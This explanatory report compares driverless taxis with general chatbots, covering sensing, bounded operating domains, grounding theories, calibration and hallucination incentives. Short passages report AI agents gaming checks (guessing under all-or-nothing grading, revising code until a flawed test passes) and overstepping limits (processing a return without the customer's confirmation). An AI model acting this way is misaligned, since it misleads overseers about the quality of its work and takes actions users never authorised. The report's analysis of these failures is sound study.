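# Sensor-grounded AI in bounded domains compared with general language models: reliability and safety

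## Sensing and limited scope as two separate properties

Artificial intelligence systems differ in where they get their information and in what people may use them for. A driverless taxi uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and its operator lets it carry passengers only in certain places and conditions. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT works mostly from text, and its users may bring it almost any request. People who compare the two usually want to know whether the taxi's kind of AI is more reliable and safer, and whether chatbots could adopt whatever makes it so. Any advantage could come from the sensors, the limits on use, or the engineering and regulation involved in putting a heavy vehicle on public roads.

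### How a driverless taxi works

Engineers usually describe a driverless car's software as a loop with four stages: perception, prediction, planning and control. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project and runs driverless taxis in several American cities, does some of the work before the loop starts by mapping each new area in detail, including kerbs, lane markers and stop signs. On the road, the software matches live sensor data against that map to work out exactly where the car is.

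Perception identifies objects, such as a cyclist or a parked van, from raw sensor measurements. Lidar units send out laser pulses and time their return, so a pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has hit something about 30 metres away. Cameras pick up what distance measurements miss, such as the colour of a traffic light. Radar measures distance and speed, and it works in rain, fog and snow. The software then predicts several paths that each nearby road user might take, and plans a trajectory and speed for the car. Control carries out the plan through the steering and brakes. Waymo's cars have duplicate steering and braking systems, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails.

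By then the car has moved, and the sensors measure a changed scene. The cycle repeats many times a second, so new measurements can soon correct a bad estimate of a cyclist's speed.

The four stages describe functions more than separate programs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a hand-written record that passes a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal from one part of the software to another. Waymo now trains its model to learn its own representation of each object, because it believes no list of variables engineers wrote would be enough.

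### How a language model works

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token across a vast body of writing. Developers then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step in this loop takes a measurement, so if an airline cancelled a flight an hour ago, the reply can reflect that only if a person or another program has added the news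 to the text.

Tools are the usual way to do this. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the set-up of a simulated airline service agent, whose tools include ones for booking and cancelling reservations, looking up a flight's status and transferring the customer to a human. The model writes the name of a tool and the details it needs, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. A model that works this way is called a language model agent. Its loop of acting and observing is a bit like the taxi's, but it observes database records, so if a record is wrong, checking it again returns the same error.

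Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text, make the two kinds of system harder to separate. Many general chatbots now accept photographs, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving VLM, trained using Google's general model Gemini, that works alongside the component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lanes around it are physically clear, a system that only measured free space might drive past, whereas the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. A separate layer of onboard software then checks the trajectories that the learned model proposes. Since the taxi contains a model related to those behind chatbots, the absence of a language model can't be what makes it safer, if it is safer.

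### Two properties and four combinations

Comparing a driverless taxi with a general chatbot mixes up two properties. One is whether the system senses the world, meaning its outputs depend on current measurements of physical things. The other is whether its use is bounded, meaning its deployers restrict it to a stated task and conditions. For vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), which FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) defines as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function".

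A system can have either property without the other.

| | Bounded use | Wide or open use |
|---|---|---|
| **Senses the world** | Driverless taxi | Driver assistance usable on most roads |
| **Works from text** | Airline service chatbot | General chatbot |

The driver-assistance example is Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, which Tesla offers for "any type of roadway", including city streets, as long as the driver actively supervises. Its scope is better described as "wide" than "open", because it only drives a car. The airline chatbot is Air India's assistant, which Microsoft says the airline built mainly on GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI. It handles questions on topics such as reservations and refunds, and it uses retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The same model could power a general chatbot, so a deployment can be bounded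 even if the model inside it is not.

Limiting where a system operates can by itself make automation much easier. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the familiar "levels" of self-driving, points to airport shuttles that have run for decades without drivers. They follow a fixed course behind physical barriers, protected from the weather. They face so few situations that they need much less sophisticated technology than a car that must handle mixed traffic in the rain.

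Suppose someone could score all four systems on one scale of harm and found 2 harmful failures per thousand tasks for the taxi and 20 for the general chatbot (invented numbers). Those two scores alone can't show how much of the gap of 18 comes from sensing and how much from limited scope. If the airline chatbot scored 3, restricting a text system's use would account for almost all of the gap, and sensors would add little. If it scored 19, restriction would account for almost none of it. Using driver assistance as the intermediate case instead might split the gap differently, because sensing may help more in a narrow domain than in a wide one.

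Comparing systems that have only one of the two properties helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of either. A Waymo taxi and a Tesla on Full Self-Driving differ in the width of their domains, but also in their sensors, maps and backup hardware. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because a collision and a wrong answer about a refund aren't measured in the same unit.

### Who supervises: the SAE levels

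The driverless taxi and driver assistance also differ in how much human supervision they need, which the SAE levels describe. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and steps in when needed. At level 3, the system does all of the driving in its domain, and the person behind the wheel may stop supervising but must take over when the system requests it. At level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If something fails, or the car is about to leave its domain, the system brings itself to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. A level 5 system would be able to do the same on any road and in any conditions that an ordinary driver could manage. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, notes in *Advanced driver assistance* that no such system is on the roads.

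Waymo's taxis are at level 4, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which needs an attentive driver throughout, fits level 2. A higher level doesn't mean a wider domain. The airport shuttle also counts as level 4, and SAE International calls the division of work between system and user "orthogonal" to the conditions of use. The level does affect who enforces the limits. Level 3 and 4 systems are designed to monitor their own domains and prevent operation outside them, while at level 2 the driver decides when it is appropriate to use the system.

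### Reliability, safety and calibration

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under the conditions it meets. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, so it depends on the severity of failures as well as their frequency. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that neither property implies the other. Her examples include a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material, and the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during descent, as engineers would have expected. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, so the spacecraft crashed even though every part, including the software, had met its requirements.

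Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a milder case, a "rolling stop" function that let cars pass through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour without halting. It worked only when seven conditions were met, including good visibility, speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less on every road into the junction, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped fully. Tesla described no malfunction and knew of no collisions, but after two meetings with the federal regulator it recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable the function, because entering such a junction without stopping may raise the risk of a crash. The function had sensors and tight limits, and by Tesla's account it worked as designed, so the problem was the design itself.

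A system can also be safe but unreliable. An example is a driverless taxi that pulls over whenever its software's confidence is low. Its passengers arrive late or not at all, but they are unhurt as long as the stopped car isn't in anyone's way.

The same distinction can arise in tests of language model agents. τ²-bench, a widely used test with simulated customers, includes an airline task. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an agent succeeds if the reservations database ends in exactly the right state and the customer has heard every required fact. *AppSci-Bench* also records whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but does not count this toward the score. Some policy violations still cause failure because, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out, the agent should refuse in certain tasks, and a forbidden change would leave the database in the wrong state. But an agent can pass if it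 reaches the right result in the wrong way, as in *CXBench*'s (2026) example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) checks separately for harms like these, such as cancelling something the customer never asked to cancel or opening an account based on a name alone.

Leveson also points out that failure exists only relative to a requirement, so nothing can count as a failure where nobody has specified or assumed one. An airline can write down what its chatbot should do, but it is much harder to write a specification for a general chatbot that people use for tax questions, poems and chest pain. Without one, its "reliability" depends partly on which tasks the tester happened to choose.

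Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 are correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. Calibration matters because a system that is sometimes wrong can still be fairly safe if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, so that a person or a fallback can take over. But a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. Good calibration on familiar inputs also may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

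### The kinds of evidence for each combination

Crash rates are available for at least one driverless taxi company, Waymo. American rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) could compare Waymo, but not its competitors, with human drivers in the same cities. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile. Other sources of safety information include recall filings and companies' own safety arguments.

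Wide driver assistance has less evidence behind it, and that evidence is more disputed. Its crash reports don't include mileage, so they can reveal a defect but can't be used to calculate a crash rate. For example, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, examined nine crashes of Teslas using the camera-only Full Self-Driving system in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect that glare or airborne obscurants had degraded its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026. Tesla publishes favourable collision statistics, but Senator Markey's office (2026) released a letter criticising them, partly because they compare new Teslas with the much older average American car. The letter is advocacy, but that objection is sound. The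 clearest independent studies, reported by IIHS (2024), found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes. They covered BMW and Nissan vehicles that had been on the road for some years, so they provide limited evidence about a system for city streets.

The evidence on airline chatbots consists of simulated tests, companies' own figures and occasional legal disputes. The companies' figures mostly measure service. Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026) gives a case resolution rate of 45%, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that Ryanair tried five models on 12,000 real customer questions before choosing one of Amazon's. Both vendors are describing their own products, and neither figure measures how many customers received wrong advice.

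A Canadian tribunal did examine the case of one such customer, Jake Moffatt. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) found that the airline's chatbot had told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travel, which the airline's policy ruled out, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The question was within the chatbot's remit, so a narrow subject did not prevent the error. The case doesn't show that a language model failed, though, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what sort of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out.

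General chatbots have the most evidence by volume: benchmark scores, developers' safety evaluations, experiments in which people use a chatbot for some task, and collected reports of harm. But they have no standard measure of use comparable to miles driven for self-driving cars, so there is no agreed way to convert reports of harm into a rate. Error rates on exam questions may also differ from those in a day's real conversations, and outsiders seldom see the mix of requests in those conversations.

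## What grounding means and why it might reduce error

People who expect sensors to make AI more reliable usually have one of two arguments in mind, both called "grounding". The philosophical argument is that a system that has only processed text can't mean anything by its words. The engineering argument is that a system that keeps measuring the world can correct its mistakes before they grow. These are separate arguments, and a system whose words have meaning in the philosophical sense could still be wrong most of the time.

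### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read the output. He had in mind programs that combine symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. He compared their position to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition consists of more unknown words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually manage it, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, because they know a language and the world it describes. Someone with no first language could only go from one unknown word to another, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in that position.

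Not every word needs its own link to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress of definitions stops once a reader knows enough of the defining words without needing definitions for them. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

Harnad proposed a sensory solution. The system would form "iconic" representations, which copy the shapes that objects cast on its sensors and allow it to tell one horse from another. It would also learn "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from donkeys and everything else. The names of those categories would be the elementary symbols, and the other symbols could be defined using them. A driverless car's perception software does something similar when it labels a shape as a cyclist. The idea is still in textbooks.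 *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes text as ungrounded and sensory input as something that can ground word meanings.

But Harnad criticised people who treated the senses as peripheral devices, such as cameras, that could be plugged into a finished symbol system, because picking out the right objects in the world is most of the difficulty. The philosopher John Searle went further and held that adding sensors would not help. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages well by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) recounts his view that adding cameras and microphones to the room would supply "just more Chinese", since their signals would reach the person as further symbols to manipulate.

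### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this worry to language models. They distinguish form (marks, bytes or sounds) from meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system that learns only from form has no way to learn meaning.

In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in one castaway's place. Small talk goes well. Then the other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus can't connect "rope" or "coconut" with anything, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!",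 which worked for similar messages before. When a bear attacks and the castaway asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

They argue that more text would not supply what the model is missing. Their software example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never shown a program's inputs and outputs. The model is then asked to run a program, but the code alone contains no information about what running it would do.

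The octopus argument has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Three years later, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller can fairly reply that their argument covers only models that learn purely by predicting strings, whereas developers now also train chatbots on people's ratings and often on images. But if so, the argument has little bearing on the chatbots people use.

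### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are philosophers, think much of the dispute comes from using one word for five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with the word "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The word and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | The word and a stored image of a dog |
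| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" with "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Two people making sure they mean the same thing by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | The word and a database of facts about dogs |

An airline chatbot that looks up documents before it answers has epistemic grounding. A driverless taxi has sensorimotor grounding if its category "cyclist" connects to camera and lidar data.

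Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect representations to further representations, whose meaning also has to be explained. A stored image of a dog, for example, is an array of numbers, and we still need to explain what makes it represent a dog. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière have not solved the problem but agrees that they have identified the right kind of grounding.

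The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for reference. A system's internal states must carry information about the thing in question, as smoke carries information about fire. Selection must also have given those states the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent fire. Nerve cells that evolved to detect edges sometimes fire when no edge is there, and so misrepresent the scene.

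Text-only models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text had dealings with the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, and they can still talk about it. The main argument for the second condition relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings. Raters favour truthful answers, and truth depends on how the world is, so training favours internal states that help the model get the world right. This is probably the weakest step, because raters can only reward what looks true to them, so training also favours answers that are merely convincing.

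If the argument works, sensors are not necessary for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that they are not sufficient. One of their examples is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match photographs with captions. They see nothing in this training that would give CLIP the function of describing the world correctly. The contrast with human ratings looks weak, since whether a caption fits a photograph also depends on what was in front of the camera. Their robot example, SayCan, is more convincing. A language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body does not improve the model's understanding of apples.

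They also imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to continue the recordings. This model would have far richer data than any chatbot, and would probably perform better as a result. But it would still be predicting the next piece of a recording, and would have no direct contact with the things recorded.

In a 2026 summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems newer than SayCan, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot act successfully. In such cases, sensing can contribute to reference because training ties it to success in the world.

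### Is there a missing link at all?

A more dismissive reply is that referential grounding is a myth. On this view, neither people nor machines have a special tie between a word and its object beyond the ability to use the word properly, so a language model that uses words properly lacks nothing. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) defends the related conclusion that these models do understand language, and he disputes the view that too little referential grounding leaves them with a shallow imitation. One of his arguments is that even a program that shuffles symbols by shape has to identify each symbol and its place in the string, which is already a minimal kind of content. That may be so, but a program can identify the string "coconut" without knowing anything about coconuts.

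Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a position in between. People judge that a speaker is referring to Paris from what the speaker can do, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, or accepting correction after calling it the capital of Germany. They can't look inside the speaker's head for a link between the word and the city. Rhee calls a speaker's organised set of such abilities and associations a "referential profile". Human profiles draw on perception, memory and emotion as well as language. A language model's profile, if it has one, is derivative, because it comes from the traces that human profiles have left in text. One attraction of this account is that a tester can check much of a profile by asking questions, without first settling what meaning is.

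Whichever of these views is right, reliability is a separate matter, so if sensors make AI more reliable, the reason has to come from engineering. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a footnote that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether its states represent anything. Prey animals may often register predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed predator, and those states still represent predators. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is still measuring temperature. Conversely, a driverless airport shuttle can stop safely at its platform whether or not anything inside it refers to the platform.

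### How feedback limits error

Suppose a vehicle estimates how far it has travelled along a straight track by counting wheel turns, and uses that estimate to decide where to stop. Each step adds a random error, equally likely to be forwards or backwards, with a root mean square size (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.1 metres. Because the errors partly cancel, the root mean square total error after $n$ steps is $0.1\sqrt{n}$ metres, which is 1.0 metre after 100 steps and 10 metres after 10,000.

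Now give the vehicle a sensor that measures its position error at each step, and let it correct half of what it measures. If $e_t$ is the error after step $t$ and $w_t$ is the next random error, then

$$e_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}e_t + w_t$$

Halving an error divides its square by four, so the average squared error $v$ settles where $v = v/4 + 0.01$. That gives $v \approx 0.0133$ and a typical error of about 0.12 metres. The typical error stays at that level however long the journey lasts, whereas the uncorrected error keeps growing.

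This calculation assumes a perfect sensor. If the sensor reads too far forward by a constant amount $b$, the vehicle corrects half of $e_t + b$:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_t + b) + w_t$$

The average error then settles at $-b$. With a bias of 0.3 metres, the average error is 0.15 metres backwards after one step, 0.225 after two and about 0.26 after three, and it approaches 0.3. At that point the sensor reads zero on average, so the vehicle makes no further correction on average. Correcting more strongly makes the error reach 0.3 metres sooner but doesn't reduce it. For the first ten steps, this vehicle would have been more accurate without the sensor.

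Sensing therefore replaces an error that accumulates with the error of the sensor. On a long journey with a good sensor, this leaves much less error, and a driverless taxi makes such corrections many times a second. Random noise in the sensor matters less than bias, but it limits how much the vehicle should rely on each reading. For example, if an unbiased sensor has a random error of 0.2 metres, correcting half the measured error gives a typical error of 0.16 metres, while correcting all of it gives 0.22 metres.

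The taxi's harder problems look more like bias than noise. Glare that hides a pedestrian from a camera in one frame will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next, so another frame from the same camera doesn't help much. Lidar or radar might help, because they fail under different conditions. A measurement can only correct a system that uses it, so some researchers remove the image to test whether vision-language models rely on it.

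Many of a chatbot's mistakes don't come from this kind of drift. If it gets a stranger's birthday wrong, the error did not build up over many steps, and a camera would not have prevented it.

### Why language models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

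Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors, and ask a program to judge which are valid. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and the program can accept those whose probability is above a cut-off. A model that seldom generated falsehoods would also be good at judging them. So if judging is hard for some kind of fact, the model must generate errors about it:

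$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges. The ratio of valid to erroneous responses, $|V|/|E|$, is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration, which the usual training on text tends to keep small. If the model misjudges 10% of the statements and the other terms are negligible, at least 20% of its outputs will be false.

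Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know only those it has seen. Many appear in the training text just once, perhaps in an obituary. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how much the training text has missed altogether. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only this training to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. It will still get Einstein's right, because the text repeats that one many times.

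The result holds even if the training text contains no errors, and the same mathematics applies to models trained on images. Kalai and colleagues trace these falsehoods to the same causes as ordinary classification errors, such as missing knowledge, poorly fitting models and inputs unlike the training data. Perception software that has to tell a cyclist from a signpost can make errors for any of these reasons. Sensors give it current information about the scene, but it still has the statistical limits of learning from examples.

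### What follows for abstaining

None of this makes falsehoods inevitable, because a system can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates. It answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The program has no sensors. It is reliable because its scope is narrow and it declines questions outside that scope, so the example supports bounded deployment rather than sensing.

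General models guess more than they should partly because of how developers test them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets a tenth of a point on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Letting a model look things up doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

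They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$, the deduction is 9 points. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected score is half a point, so it should answer.

For this to work, the model's confidence has to match how often it is right, and later training can weaken that match. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

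The right penalty also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to build real harms into a general benchmark, because those harms vary with the application and the user. This is easier in a bounded deployment. For example, an airline can estimate what a wrong answer about refunds costs and set its chatbot's threshold accordingly.

### Feedback without sensors

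Language model agents can also check their work as they go. An agent that writes a program can compile it, run tests on it, read the error messages and try again. Another can query a database to see whether a booking went through. Even without a camera, these checks serve much the same purpose as the vehicle's position sensor, because their results don't depend only on what the model predicted.

Even Bender and Koller accept that unit tests, which pair an input with the output a piece of code should produce, add something that text alone lacks. They concede that a learner able to interpret such tests could conceivably learn what Java programs mean, and they call this "partial grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the meaning in a tool-using agent would belong to the model, a planning module or the whole loop. This hardly matters for reliability, since a failed test exposes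 the mistake in all three cases.

A hypothetical example shows how much such checks could help. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the result. Only about 37% of attempts will succeed ($0.99^{100}$). If a check after each step catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, about 90% will succeed. Real mistakes may not be independent, because an agent that misunderstands the task may get many steps wrong for the same reason, so researchers have to run agents repeatedly to find out how consistent they are.

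Software checks can also be biased, as sensors can. If the test for a refund calculator requires 90 dollars where the airline's policy allows 80, an agent that revises the program until the test passes will set the refund 10 dollars too high, and the test will give it no reason to correct the error. Gaps in the tests are probably a more common problem, since a program can pass every test and still fail in a case nobody thought of.

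The effect of a check also depends on what happens when an answer fails it. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real software, accepts a repair if it passes the unit tests and gives a model no credit for saying it can't find one. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is the same all-or-nothing grading that rewards guessing elsewhere. The tests catch bad repairs, but a model loses nothing by submitting a doubtful one.

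So the useful property may be checkable feedback, of which sensors are one source. A coding agent gets plenty of it. A chatbot advising someone about chest pain gets very little, because nothing tests the advice before the person acts on it, and adding a camera would help only if it could show what was wrong. The coding agent can also try changes on a disposable copy of the program, which is an advantage over the taxi, whose mistakes happen in traffic. But someone has to write the agent's tests in advance, whereas the taxi's lidar measures the distance to whatever is in its path, including objects no engineer expected.

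## How operating domains are specified and enforced

Engineers have to decide in advance where and when a driverless taxi may drive, even though its lidar can measure objects they didn't expect. These limits reduce risk only if something keeps the taxi within them. A clock or a map is enough to enforce some limits, but others depend on the taxi's own cameras and software, which may be failing at the time.

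### What an operational design domain contains

SAE International's J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes an operational design domain (ODD) as a set of operating conditions. These can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

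ISO 34503, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), provides a full list of conditions to fill in, which J3016 does not. Its draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery elements are things with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light, airborne particles and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are things that move, including other traffic and the vehicle itself.

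Under the draft's rules, a broad condition includes every narrower condition within it. A manufacturer that lists "rainfall" without a limit is claiming that its vehicle can handle a downpour. If the vehicle can only handle light rain, the manufacturer has to say so, for example by setting a limit of 2.5 millimetres per hour. Limits can also depend on each other, as in ISO's example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 km/h on a dry day but only 40 km/h in rain. They can also include durations, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

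Specifying an operating domain in more detail makes its boundary clearer but harder to manage. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where it affects the vehicle, for instance where low sun blinds a particular camera. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) instead compresses the ISO scheme into a short code covering country, road users, road type, weather and light, speed, and any extra requirements. The code leaves out wind and temperature, which is reasonable for comparing products, but a vehicle that has to decide whether to keep driving needs more detail.

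### Where the vehicle will really be used

A vehicle may meet conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its engineers designed it for. ISO defines the target operational domain as the real-world conditions a vehicle may experience in deployment. The current operational domain is the set of conditions it is experiencing now. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also distinguishes the ODD from the target domain. FAME's glossary, however, lists both "target operational domain" and "current operational domain" as synonyms for ODD.

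Suppose a town wants a driverless shuttle to run 250 days a year, and the roads are icy on ten of them. The shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) excludes ice, but its target domain includes it. On an icy morning, the current domain is outside the ODD, and someone or something has to keep the shuttle in its depot. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle might meet, so a longer ODD document wouldn't remove the problem. ISO therefore asks for an objectively defined boundary and a way for the vehicle to fall back when it crosses it.

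### From a written limit to a stopped vehicle

According to Hawkins, a developer who has defined the operating conditions must also show that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

To detect when a vehicle is leaving its operational design domain (ODD), the system measures each condition as it drives and compares the result with the ODD. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may do this instead. The system also has to forecast conditions, since a vehicle that detects dense fog only after entering it has already left its domain. ISO asks for enough warning to respond. At 25 km/h, ten seconds' warning means detecting the problem about 70 metres ahead.

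A brief change in conditions doesn't always count as leaving the operational design domain. SAE International describes a level 3 motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by using a map and following the vehicle in front, but if they fade for longer, it prompts the person behind the wheel to take over. The system determines which case applies, so even a written limit depends partly on the system's assessment.

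When a system is about to leave its operating domain, it can restrict itself, for example by slowing down in rain. A level 3 system can also hand over control to the person on board. In an example from SAE International, a radar sensor fails and the car keeps driving at a reduced speed for several seconds while the person gets ready to take over.

A level 4 system may ask for remote assistance from a person elsewhere, who gives the vehicle information or advice but doesn't drive it. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The remote assistant, who sees only what the vehicle's cameras show, recognizes the object as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Industry guidance from AVSC (2023) describes the situations that should trigger such a request. The definition of remote assistance in BSI (2023) excludes fallback and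 any immediate safety-critical intervention. Remote assistance helps a vehicle continue its trip, but nobody should count on it to prevent a collision one second away.

If none of this is enough, the vehicle goes to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It may stop in its lane, or first pull onto the shoulder or return to a depot. Some risk remains, especially if the vehicle stops in a live lane. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that when and how a vehicle stops after a fault affects safety.

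### A low-speed shuttle

Here is an invented ODD for a level 4 shuttle that carries passengers around a town centre at up to 25 km/h.

| Condition | Limit | How the shuttle can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A mapped loop of 3 km | Map |
| Road speed limit | 30 km/h or less | Map |
| Time of day | Sunrise to sunset | Clock and calendar |
| Rain | Less than 2.5 mm per hour | Perception |
| Obstructions | No roadworks or parked vehicle blocking the lane | Perception |
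| Crowding | At most 10 people within 10 metres | Perception |
| Visibility | A pedestrian in dark clothes visible at 30 metres | No reliable measurement |
| Road grip | No ice on the road ahead | No reliable measurement |

The map and clock conditions are close to exact. The shuttle must determine its own position, and its map can be out of date, but the operator can check both before the day's service begins. The perceived conditions require sensors and, for obstructions and crowds, software that recognises what the sensors pick up. If the shuttle fails to detect three of the people around it, it will also undercount the crowd.

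Visibility is harder to check because an image with no pedestrian in it could mean either that the road is empty or that the sensors missed someone. The shuttle can measure how clearly a familiar building appears, but a person in dark clothes may disappear from the image before the building does.

The less grip the shuttle has, the farther ahead it needs to see. At 25 km/h, with half a second to react and full braking, it stops in about 7 metres on dry asphalt (assuming a friction coefficient of 0.7). On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 28 metres. Wheel slip can reveal the grip under the wheels but not around the next bend, and thin ice can look like a wet road.

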